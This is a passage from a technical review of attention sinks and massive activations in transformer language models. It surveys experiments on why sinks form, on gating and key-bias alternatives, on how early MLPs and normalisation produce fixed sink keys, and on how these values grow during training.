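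The constraint can't fully explain sinks. It applies from the first training step, but sinks take a thousand steps or more to form. It also doesn't account for why so many heads have surplus attention.

### What the necessity proof assumes

Ran-Milo's theorem about the trigger task, introduced in the previous section, connects the constraint to a specific need. How widely the theorem applies depends on its assumptions.

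Each input vector has three coordinates that mark it as the BOS token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining coordinates hold content, which is all zeros for the BOS token and drawn independently from a continuous distribution for the other tokens. The layer has attention but no MLP or positional encoding, and the error is the worst case over all inputs and positions, not an average. The proof relies on the content being random, because the value matrix then has no direction that can be safely discarded. Real text is more redundant, and a language model's training loss is an average, which can be low despite some leakage.

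The theorem also covers only models with one head per layer. With two heads, a layer could solve the task without a sink at ordinary positions. Both heads would average the earlier tokens and write opposite results, which cancel. At the trigger, one head would attend to the BOS token instead, so the other's average would no longer be cancelled. Yet when Ran-Milo trained a model with two layers of two heads on sequences of 16 tokens, all four heads developed strong sinks. In a model with four layers of four heads, only some heads did. Gradient descent apparently finds the sink even where other solutions exist.

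Fesser and colleagues saw the same preference in a toy task. A single attention head received random vectors and had to output zero for those pointing towards a fixed direction and reproduce the others. In all the runs they tested, training gave one token a value close to zero and made the queries that needed a zero output attend to it, although the head could also have produced the zeros by letting several values cancel.

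According to Ran-Milo, the proof also holds beyond softmax, for any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant and in which adding a token never increases the weight of an existing one. Sigmoid weights divided by their sum meet both conditions, which is consistent with sinks returning in Gu and colleagues' experiment. Unnormalised sigmoid weights fail the first condition, and so does a softmax with a zero-value key bias if attention to the bias isn't counted. In both cases, the weights on real tokens can all fall towards zero.

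### Over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep many heads inactive, which limits how much the attention layers mix information between positions. If a network only averages its tokens, layer after layer, their vectors converge until the model can no longer tell them apart, which researchers call rank collapse. Residual connections and MLPs slow this down, but Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models with long contexts still risk "over-mixing" without sinks.

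They measure mixing by sensitivity, meaning how much the vector at position $j$ after $L$ layers changes when the input at position $i$ changes slightly. A change can travel from $i$ to $j$ along many paths, staying where it is in some layers and moving to a later position in others. Their bound adds up all these paths:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^L \sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} \bar A^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\,\bar A^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}}\cdots \bar A^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

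Here $\bar A^{(\ell)}_{ab}$ is the attention from position $a$ to position $b$ in layer $\ell$, summed over the $H$ heads. When $a = b$ it also includes $1/H$ for the residual connection. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change.

Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so a change to a later token cannot spread through it. Attention to the first token therefore leaves less weight for the paths along which such changes spread. Suppose a model has ten layers with one head each, and every position after the first gives the first token a share $s$ of its attention. Each layer then multiplies the total weight of the paths from later tokens by $(1-s)+1$, where the final 1 comes from the residual connection. After ten layers, the total is $2^{10}=1{,}024$ when $s=0$ and $1.2^{10}$, or about 6, when $s=0.8$.

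A smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller effect. The derivation also leaves out the normalisation layers and treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would alter them too. Barbero and colleagues therefore checked the prediction in Gemma 7B. They changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the positions and layers. It spread much further when they removed the BOS token, and the attention patterns became smoother. In a second test, with prompts asking for increasingly long sums, the final vectors lay closer to their common average without the BOS token than with it, and this difference grew with the length of the prompt.

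This shows that the trained model relies on its sink to limit mixing. It is weaker evidence about why training created the sink, since removing the BOS token can disable a model that has learned to depend on it. In one of Barbero and colleagues' own models, trained with the BOS token always first, removing it cut the sink rate from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56, damage that would worsen almost any measure of healthy processing.

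The account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. The share of heads with sinks rises from 46% in Llama 3.1 8B to 78% in Llama 3.1 405B, which fits the first prediction, but those models differ in depth, width and number of heads at once. Gu and colleagues compared sizes within five model families and found a clear increase only in Pythia. Their lower threshold of 0.3 may hide a trend in the Llama models, where nearly every head already passes it.

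Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training sequences. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths, until the increase levelled off. Validation losses were similar at all lengths. Gu and colleagues found that a narrow attention window, which limits each position to the most recent tokens, prevents sinks. Both results are consistent with over-mixing, but they could also have another explanation. A longer context contains more irrelevant tokens, so a head with nothing to add has more unwanted material to suppress.

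### Head dimension and short-range heads

Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who take a different view of context length, noticed that sink heads attend mostly to tokens close to the query, apart from the sink itself. In their account, a sink lets such a head avoid attending to distant text, and training creates sinks because much of next-word prediction depends on local context.

To test this, they trained 7-billion-parameter models with a loss computed only over a certain range of positions:

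| Positions that count towards the loss | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

Lengthening the context hardly changed the ratio as long as early positions were included. Excluding them made the ratio collapse, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues take as confirmation that sinks serve short-range prediction.

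The first row is hard to reconcile with the near absence of sinks at 128 tokens in Barbero and colleagues' models, although a model about sixty times larger, trained on twenty times as much text, may form sinks more readily. The collapse in the lower rows is also hard to interpret, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured every sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens. The last three models were not trained on predictions from positions before 1,024, so the measurement covers only positions that had no direct training task. Heads at position 3,000 might still use a sink. Measuring there would show whether long-range training removes sinks or only limits their use to later positions.

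In a similar small experiment, Rizwan and colleagues trained models of about one million parameters on sequences of 96 tokens that hide a key and its value among filler and end with a question. When the loss covered every position, the first token received 31.6% of the attention on average. When it covered only the answer, the first token received 4.9%. An even split under a causal mask would give it 4.4%, so the second model had practically no sink. The three runs with the full loss varied widely, from 8.9% to 45.5%, but all were above the three runs with the reduced loss, which ranged from 4.6% to 5.1%.

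Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the training objective creates the sink. But in the second case, most of the positions they measured carried no loss, as in the 7-billion-parameter models. Both models also found the right value only about a third of the time, compared with a quarter for picking a value from the sequence at random. The safest reading of the two experiments is that sinks form at positions where the model has to predict something. One further run supports the link with surplus attention. With half of the filler randomised, the sink took 43.8% of the attention, compared with 9.5% when only 15% of the filler was random and the model could predict most of the rest by looking back.

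It is also unclear how a sink could favour near tokens over far ones. For two ordinary tokens $j$ and $m$,

$$\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = e^{s_{ij}-s_{im}}$$

and the sink does not appear in this ratio. It lowers both weights by the same factor. A short-range head needs its own logits to prefer near tokens, and the sink helps by absorbing attention when no nearby token matches. The short-range account thus describes one kind of head that benefits from a no-op, and it doesn't require a separate mechanism.

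The other main finding from the same models concerns the dimension of each head. A head with few dimensions has little room to keep the sink's key apart from ordinary keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the dimension in two ways, first with 32 heads per layer throughout and then with the product of heads and dimension fixed at 4,096:

| Head dimension | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
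| Sink ratio, 32 heads | 4.1% | 9.8% | 27.9% | 37.7% | 46.0% | – |
| Sink ratio, fixed product | 11.0% | 30.8% | 41.1% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 52.1% |

The second series is the better test because it keeps the attention layer's total capacity constant, and sinks still become almost five times as common. Perplexity also improves, from 10.7 to 10.1, so better optimisation may account for part of the rise. Dimension affects whether a head can form a sink, which is separate from whether it needs one.

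### Heads with a built-in way to be silent

If sinks exist because heads lack an off switch, a model with such a switch should not need them. The simplest switch is a number in the softmax denominator. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the extra logit in the gpt-oss models as a learned bias in each head. Calling the bias $b$, the weights become

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

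*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards $b$'s share and doesn't rescale the rest. This is almost the same as Gu and colleagues' key bias with zero value, except that $b$ is the same for every query. Suppose the invented head from the previous section had $b=4$ instead of its sink token. When nothing matches, the three ordinary tokens would still get a weight of 0.017 each, but the output would shrink from 0.10 to 0.03 because there would be no sink value to add.

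An earlier proposal, softmax-1, adds a fixed 1 to the denominator, which amounts to $b = 0$. Su and colleagues report that it cut first-token attention from 65% to 3.3%. Much of gpt-oss's attention goes to the extra logit, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b still has sinks on its first token, especially in the middle layers. The paper suggests that the extra logit is an incomplete substitute because it has no value vector. A head can't use it to add a constant to the residual stream, so the model may keep using the first token for that purpose.

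Gu and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well, since their key bias removed the first-token sink entirely even though its value was zero. A constant may be useful in a model with 20 billion parameters but not in one with 60 million. The fixed $b$ could also matter because, unlike a key bias, it can't vary with the query. No experiment has yet compared a constant logit, a zero-value key and a learned value in a large model.

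A gate acts after the softmax instead. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output $y_i$ of each head by a factor computed from the current token:

$$y_i' = y_i \odot \sigma\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_i)\,W_\theta\big)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps every entry between 0 and 1, and $W_\theta$ is learned. In layer 21 of a 15-billion-parameter test model from Alibaba's Qwen team, the gate reduced first-token attention from 83% to 4%. The team later used output gates in Qwen3-Next.

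Both Qiu and colleagues and Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried weaker gates, and their results show which property of the gate matters. The table combines these results, including several of Qiu and colleagues' figures as reproduced by Rizwan and colleagues. The columns use different measures, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Gate | Average first-token attention, 15B model (Qiu and colleagues) | Sink ratio, 7B model (Sun, Canziani and colleagues) |
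|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| On the output, from the current token, separate for each head | 4.8% | 4.5% to 6.4% |
| On the output, from the current token, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 41.3% to 42.2% |
| On the values | 29.7% | – |

Only a gate that acts on each head separately and depends on the current token removes most sinks. A shared gate can't turn off one head and leave the others on. A gate on the values depends on the token that supplies the value, so it has the same effect for all later queries, but a head may need to be off for one query and on for the next. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also tried gates computed from the position alone or from the original token embedding, and the sink ratios were still 41.1% and 31.1%, respectively. They conclude that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate that responds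 to context.

Gates also improve the models, but this may have little to do with the sink. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the full output gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. The gate on the values lowered it to 5.82, even though nearly 30% of the attention still went to the first token. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinearity that gating adds between $W_V$ and $W_O$, which otherwise act as a single linear map.

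These comparisons count against the simplest version of the over-mixing account, in which a model only needs less mixing overall. If that were true, training could shrink $W_O$ in every head, and no sink would be necessary. A gate that is the same for every input has much the same effect as a smaller $W_O$, yet it leaves most sinks in place. The model must therefore need heads that mix strongly at some positions and hardly at all at others. This is compatible with the no-op account, which describes how a head switches off at some positions, while over-mixing offers a reason why a deep network would switch heads off so often.

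The experiments don't show how much of the need for heads to output almost nothing comes from over-mixing and how much from heads whose particular function doesn't apply to the input. A closed gate and small sigmoid weights both reduce mixing and turn off an irrelevant head, so their success supports either explanation. The experiments do show, at least in the models tested, that some forms of attention can model language well without a first-token sink.

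Gating also doesn't remove everything that looks like a sink. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gates eliminated no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcasting sinks, which send a shared vector to many positions. Registers, which are extra tokens with no image content, took over most of the attention but still contained both kinds of sink.

Gates also have to learn to close during training. In Rizwan and colleagues' one-million-parameter models, gating lowered first-token attention only from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between runs. The average gate value in these models was 0.69 after 1,500 steps, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' fully trained model, so most heads were still adding output at most positions.

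Rizwan and colleagues designed their study to test whether gates and similar changes still work at a context of one million tokens, but their trials so far reach only 768 tokens. They have fixed a protocol for Kimi K3 in advance, with measurements at seven lengths from 4,000 tokens to a million. The protocol covers only the 24 of the model's 93 layers that compute attention weights over the whole context. They will consider the sink problem solved if the average first-token share is below 5% at every length, and unsolved if the share is above 20% at any length.

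## How massive activations make the sink's key

A key bias gives a head the same key to attend to in every text. Ordinary models lack this parameter, so they must make a fixed key from one of the text's own tokens. Most of the large models that researchers have examined do this with massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream. These values occur at only a few tokens, usually including the first.

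### The discovery in 2024

By 2021 researchers had seen values of up to 3,000 in a few coordinates of GPT-2. Sun, Chen and colleagues named massive activations in 2024 and connected them with attention sinks. They loosely defined a massive activation as a value above 100 that is also about 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found a largest value of 2,622 where the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced about 40,000 values in the residual stream after a given layer, and at most four were massive. These were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

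LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2 have massive activations only at the first token, while Mistral-7B also has them at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention concentrated on the tokens with massive activations in the models whose attention patterns they examined.

The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. To test whether the model uses these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them only at the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the model as usual. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five benchmarks.

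| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting an equal number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. The models therefore need large values in these places, but the slight variation in those values from text to text doesn't matter.

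### How an MLP produces the huge values

In 2026 Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations to one or two early MLPs. The MLPs in Llama models apply two linear maps side by side, pass the result of one through a function called SiLU, and multiply the two results. SiLU is $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $z$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. Let $x$ be the normalised input, $g_j$ and $u_j$ the weights of hidden unit $j$ in the two maps, and $D_{kj}$ the weight from that unit to output coordinate $k$. The MLP then adds

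$$y_k = \sum_j D_{kj}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x)$$

to coordinate $k$ of the residual stream.

In Llama 2 7B, SiLU hardly changes its inputs when the token is one that develops massive activations. Leaving it out turns the sum into a quadratic form:

$$y_k \approx x^\top S_k\,x, \qquad S_k = \tfrac12\sum_j D_{kj}\big(g_j u_j^\top + u_j g_j^\top\big)$$

For the coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is far larger than all the others. If $s$ is its eigenvector, with length 1, then

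$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2(s,x)$$

The last step uses the length of a normalised vector, which is $\sqrt d$ if we count the learned gain as part of the weights. Llama 2 7B has $d = 4096$. If we set $\lambda_k$ to 1 for illustration, a token with a cosine of 0.8 to $s$ receives about 2,620 in coordinate $k$, while a token with a cosine of 0.05 receives about 10. The larger cosine is 16 times the smaller one, and squaring makes the output 256 times larger.

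The large eigenvalue comes from a few hidden units that have very large output weights $D_{kj}$ and whose vectors $g_j$ and $u_j$ point in nearly the same direction. All the affected coordinates share almost the same $s$, so they become large together, in proportions set by their eigenvalues. The four largest values that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the first two belong to one token and the last two to another, the ratios within each token are 1.69 and 1.68, which fit this explanation well.

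Leaving out SiLU doesn't work for every model. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, compared SiLU's inputs and outputs at the first token in six models and found them similar only in LLaMA-2-7B, with a cosine of 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the cosine was 0.23. The squaring survives, however. Mao and colleagues proved that if a single input coordinate $i$ takes a large positive value $z$, the MLP's output approaches

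$$y \approx z^2 \sum_{j:\; g_{ji}>0} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,D_j$$

where $D_j$ is the vector of output weights of unit $j$. SiLU switches off the units with a negative $g_{ji}$ and lets the others through.

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the decisive coordinate is 894, and one of the 8,192 hidden units accounts for nearly the whole sum. The first token has a value of about 8.8 in coordinate 894, while all its other coordinates are below 2 in the example Mao and colleagues show. Even random input vectors produced massive activations when they moved each vector's largest entry into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into coordinate 0 or 1742. This agrees with the earlier account if the direction $s$ lies nearly along a single coordinate axis.

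The normalisation before the MLP also contributes to the massive activation. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the normalisation's gains in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B enlarge the first token much more than other tokens. Without this normalisation, the massive activation was much smaller but still lasted through the network. When the MLP was removed, large values appeared and then faded.

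Squaring makes the jump sudden, but a model can also reach large values gradually. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with either a single linear map or extra attention layers in place of the usual MLP. The largest value was 3,818 in the standard model, 688 with the linear map, and 637 with the extra attention layers. In both modified models it built up over several layers, and both had more sinks than the standard model.

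### From huge values to a fixed key

Once an MLP has written a huge value into the residual stream, the value persists because later layers only add to it, and their contributions to the affected coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that in networks without residual connections, massive activations still appear in early layers but mostly don't reach later ones.

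Near the end of the network, one or more MLPs cancel the huge values by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the blocks that add the huge values step-up blocks and the blocks that cancel them step-down blocks. They count attention and the MLP as separate blocks, so each layer has two.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
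| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 (MLP of layer 2) | 62 (MLP of layer 31) |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 (MLP of layer 7) | 70 and 72 (MLPs of layers 35 and 36) |

Between these blocks, each layer normalises the token's residual stream before using it. The table below shows the effect on a toy residual stream with six coordinates, leaving out the gain. For the first token and the full stop, the first two entries are the LLaMA2-7B values from above. All other entries are invented.

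| Token | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 2622, −1547, 0.2, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 2.11, −1.24, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Full stop | 802, −477, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, −0.2 | 2.11, −1.25, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Ordinary token | 0.3, −0.2, 0.2, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 1.12, −0.75, 0.75, −1.12, 0.37, 1.49 |

Normalisation divides the first token's vector by 1,243, which leaves moderate values in two coordinates and almost nothing in the others. The full stop's vector had different contents and was less than a third as long, but normalisation turns it into practically the same vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between such tokens varied before the step-up block and was close to 1 after it.

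A nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key. If $C$ is the set of affected coordinates and $w_c$ is row $c$ of $W_K$, the key is

$$k_1 \approx \sum_{c\in C} x_c\,w_c$$

In LLaMA2-7B, where the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, the two values $x_c$ are about 55 and −33, so the sink's key depends almost entirely on two rows of $W_K$. Ordinary tokens have small values in those coordinates, so training can adjust these rows with little effect on their keys. The sink's value vector likewise depends almost entirely on two rows of $W_V$, and it can be short if those rows are short or their contributions cancel.

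A head's queries determine whether it uses this key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the queries in sink heads lie closer to the sink's key than to ordinary keys. In other heads, the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys or about equally close to both, so the same massive activation can produce a sink in one head but not in another.

The order of events across layers fits this chain. Shi and colleagues saw the massive activation appear in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B and the sink in layer 8. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) compared the layer where the BOS token's values jump most with the layer where the attention it receives jumps most. The jump in values came two layers before the jump in attention in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia-410m, and in the same layer in Llama-3-8B.

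The cancellation at the end probably helps the model predict the next token at the sink's own position. If the huge values remained, the final normalisation would reduce almost any first token to the same vector, and the model could hardly use that token to predict the second one.

### Changing one coordinate of the first token

In October 2026 Mao and colleagues tested the chain by intervening at its start. They gave LLaMA-3.2-1B ten sentences and overwrote only coordinate 894 of the first token at the input to the second layer's MLP. They measured the average attention to the first token in the third layer.

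With the coordinate at its original value of about 8.8, the first token received 0.89 of the attention in the next layer. Setting the coordinate to −7.5 or lower removed the massive activation and reduced this share to about 0.46. The standard deviation across sentences was below 0.03. Since the intervention changed only one number in one token, this is good evidence that the massive activation causes much of the attention to the first token in this model.

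But setting the coordinate to zero had no such effect, and attention stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards. Mao and colleagues describe the coordinate as controlling the massive activation, but ordinary tokens have values between about −0.8 and 1 in it without developing massive activations, so it can't alone determine whether a token develops one. One possible explanation is that the first token's other coordinates also push the decisive hidden unit above zero, and only a strongly negative value in coordinate 894 pushes it below, where SiLU shuts it off.

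The remaining 0.46 is also hard to interpret because short sentences inflate this average, as they do the sink rate. Perfectly even attention would give 0.29 in a ten-token sentence and 0.18 in a twenty-token one. Some of the sink probably survived, but 0.46 overstates how much.

### Sinks without massive activations

The chain describes how ordinary pre-norm models make the sink's key. It does not follow that every model needs massive activations to have a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in their normalisation:

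| Normalisation | Largest value | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Before and after each block ("sandwich") | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

Sandwich normalisation limits how much each block adds to the residual stream, so a single MLP can't write a value in the thousands. DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a bounded function that acts on each coordinate separately, so one huge coordinate can't shrink the others to produce a sparse vector, as it did in the toy example. Yet the DynamicTanh model had the most sinks, and it still used the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the model makes this token stand out in some other way, which they do not identify.

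Massive activations can also grow without sinks becoming more common. Turning off weight decay made sinks rarer but raised the largest activation to 12,275. The model trained only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 had few sinks on short test texts, yet its largest activation reached 38,470. The toy example suggests why the extra size doesn't add sinks, since multiplying the first token's vector by ten leaves its normalised form unchanged.

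A sink on a key bias needs no massive activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations, whereas a GPT-2 with a learned sink token at the start still had them. The sink token passes through the same layers and $W_K$ as any other token, while a key bias is already a fixed key. In the key-bias models of Gu and colleagues, described in the previous section, the sink also moved from the first token to the bias.

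In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tested whether massive activations appear only because one residual stream has to serve both as working memory and as the source of the final prediction. Vemula split the stream into a part that the layers could overwrite freely and a protected part from which the model makes its prediction. Models with 160 million and 290 million parameters still formed the massive activation at the first token, inside the protected part. Vemula takes this as a sign that massive activations have a function. They can have a function and still be replaceable, so this is compatible with the normalisation experiments, which show that models can form sinks by other means when training makes massive activations difficult.

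### Clamping the coordinates in trained models

A finished model may rely on massive activations even though a model can be trained without them. In July 2026, Li tested three finished models by clamping the three coordinates with the largest massive activations to zero or to the layer's median at every layer. The table gives the average attention to the BOS token and the loss before and after clamping.

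| Model | Attention before | Attention after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping three random coordinates instead raised the loss by at most 0.18. The massive activations thus matter in all three models, but the sink depends on them only in Llama-3-8B. Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama uses the simpler normalisation described earlier and applies rotary encoding to the whole query and key, while GPT-2 and Pythia use standard layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean. The three models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of normalisation.

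Li describes the effect in Llama as surgical because average attention to the current and previous tokens hardly changed, but the other figures suggest broader damage. The heads seem to have spread their attention almost evenly over all the tokens. The average entropy of the attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84, and perfectly even attention over texts of 128 tokens would give about 3.88. Even attention would also give the current token an average of 0.042, close to the 0.044 that Li measured after clamping. Llama's loss rose to 14.1, which is worse than the 11.8 expected from random guessing among its 128,256 tokens. But damage alone doesn't remove a sink, since GPT-2 and Pythia kept theirs despite large increases in loss.

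The GPT-2 result conflicts with an earlier one. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) describes a similar test that left the residual stream alone and zeroed only the parts of $W_K$ that multiply the three massive coordinates. This reduced the sink, while zeroing three random parts had almost no effect.

Normalisation could explain the disagreement. In the toy example, it shrinks the first token's sixth coordinate from 0.4 to 0.0003, because the two huge values make the divisor large. If we zero the rows of $W_K$ that multiply the huge values, the rest of the vector is still tiny, so the key almost vanishes. If we instead clamp the huge values themselves, the divisor shrinks too, and the sixth coordinate becomes 1.79. Any information in the other coordinates then reaches the key without being scaled down so much. In GPT-2, that information could include a trace of the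 position embedding, which might be enough to restore the sink. Nobody has yet tested this, and Li's results come from only eight sequences.

### Weakening a sink and removing it

Shi and colleagues asked whether a less rigid sink would improve a model. Their method, published in May 2026, takes the first token's input to attention, from the layer where the massive activation appears, and zeroes the coordinates with the largest normalisation gains. They tried it on Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning, and also during fine-tuning so that the model could adapt. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

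| Share of coordinates masked | 0 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked only after fine-tuning | 64.43 | 64.91 | 64.88 | 64.74 | 64.63 | 37.89 |
| Masked during fine-tuning | 64.43 | 64.92 | 64.73 | 64.76 | 64.88 | 62.24 |

Partial masking weakened the sink and raised the average score by up to half a point, while full masking without further training severely hurt performance. Shi and colleagues conclude that a model benefits from a weaker sink but not from losing it. The gain is small, however, and did not hold for Llama-3.1-8B, where masking after fine-tuning slightly lowered scores on all five benchmarks they tried.

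Full masking also removes more than the sink. Qwen3-4B has no BOS token, so its first token is usually part of the text, and zeroing that token's whole input to attention hides it from all later positions. The model trained with full masking recovered most of the loss, which suggests that much of the collapse came from suddenly changing a finished model.

The choice of coordinates to mask makes a large difference. When Shi and colleagues masked those with the largest values instead, accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 80.3% to 49.2%, about the level of guessing. Masking the coordinates with the largest gains first may work because it mostly spares the massive ones. In a small model that other researchers trained from scratch, the massive coordinates had unusually low gains, so such a mask would reach them late.

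### How massive activations grow during training

Normalisation hides a token's length from the next block, so it isn't obvious why training should make a few values so large. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) offers a reason that reverses part of the chain. A token that many later positions attend to also collects gradients from all of them during training, mainly through its key and value. When these gradients pass back through the normalisation, their size at the residual stream obeys

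$$\|\nabla_h L\| \;\le\; \frac{\max_r |g_r|\;\|\nabla_{\mathrm{LN}(h)} L\|}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}$$

where $g$ is the gain again and $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ is the root mean square of the token's coordinates. Making $h$ ten times longer leaves the forward computation unchanged but cuts this limit to a tenth. On this account, the sink creates a need for massive activations because they keep its gradients under control. A change that weakened gradients through the values suppressed massive activations while the sinks remained. This doesn't contradict the earlier chain, because massive activations could both supply the sink's key and protect it during training.

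McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested this relation in a 51-million-parameter model. They removed large coordinates one at a time and found that the gradient multiplied by $\mathrm{rms}(h)$ stayed almost constant. Removing the largest coordinate changed the token's root mean square by only about 5%. So the token's total size controls the gradient, and no single coordinate has a special role.

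The same study explains what stops the growth. Weight decay shrinks the weights that write a massive activation, and the shrinkage increases with their size. Suppose the activation has size $m$, the weights grow in proportion to it, and the push from training falls as $c/m$. Growth stops when the push equals the pull of a weight decay $\lambda$:

$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda\,m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

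Four times as much weight decay should therefore halve the peak. McClendon and colleagues measured peaks that scaled roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, and without weight decay they saw no peak during the run. They chose the $c/m$ form to match this scaling, so the formula summarises the data rather than independently predicting them. It also doesn't cover the decline after the peak. At normal weight decay, the massive activation shrank while the weights that produce it kept growing, and the cause is unknown.

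Massive activations also depend on the optimiser. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradient that supports a massive activation is about a hundred times weaker than weight decay. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, which amplifies small but persistent gradients. After this division, the push on the large coordinates exceeds weight decay, while random coordinates receive almost no push.

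Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differed only in their seed, and no coordinate was among the top three in more than one version. In the standard version, the final top three were the largest from about step 4,000 of 143,000. Other large coordinates then faded, and between step 16,000 and the end, the top three's share of the first token's squared length rose from 55% to 99%. The model thus gradually approaches the toy example's nearly constant direction, long after the sink has formed.

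At step 16,000, the coordinates could still partly replace one another. Removing any one of the top three lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08. When Li clamped the same three coordinates in the finished model, attention to the BOS token rose. Either the sink comes to depend less on these coordinates later in training, or the two ways of removing them have different effects.

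## How the model tells which token is first

An early MLP produces massive activations only for tokens whose vectors lie close to one particular direction. The first token's vector does in almost any text, whatever the word, so something before that MLP must mark it. The model has three possible cues. The causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. The BOS token has its own embedding, which a model can learn to recognise at any position. The positional scheme may also label the first position, but this cue seems to matter little in models with rotary encoding, since the sink remained when Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position.

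### One value, unmixed

At position 1, the sum in the attention formula has a single term. Because $A_{11}=1$, every head outputs

$$o_1 = v_1 W_O$$

whereas at later positions a head usually outputs an average of several different values. The MLP brings in nothing from other tokens either. If $F_\ell$ stands for everything that layer $\ell$ does to a token that attends only to itself, then

$$h_1^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_1^{(0)} = e_1$$

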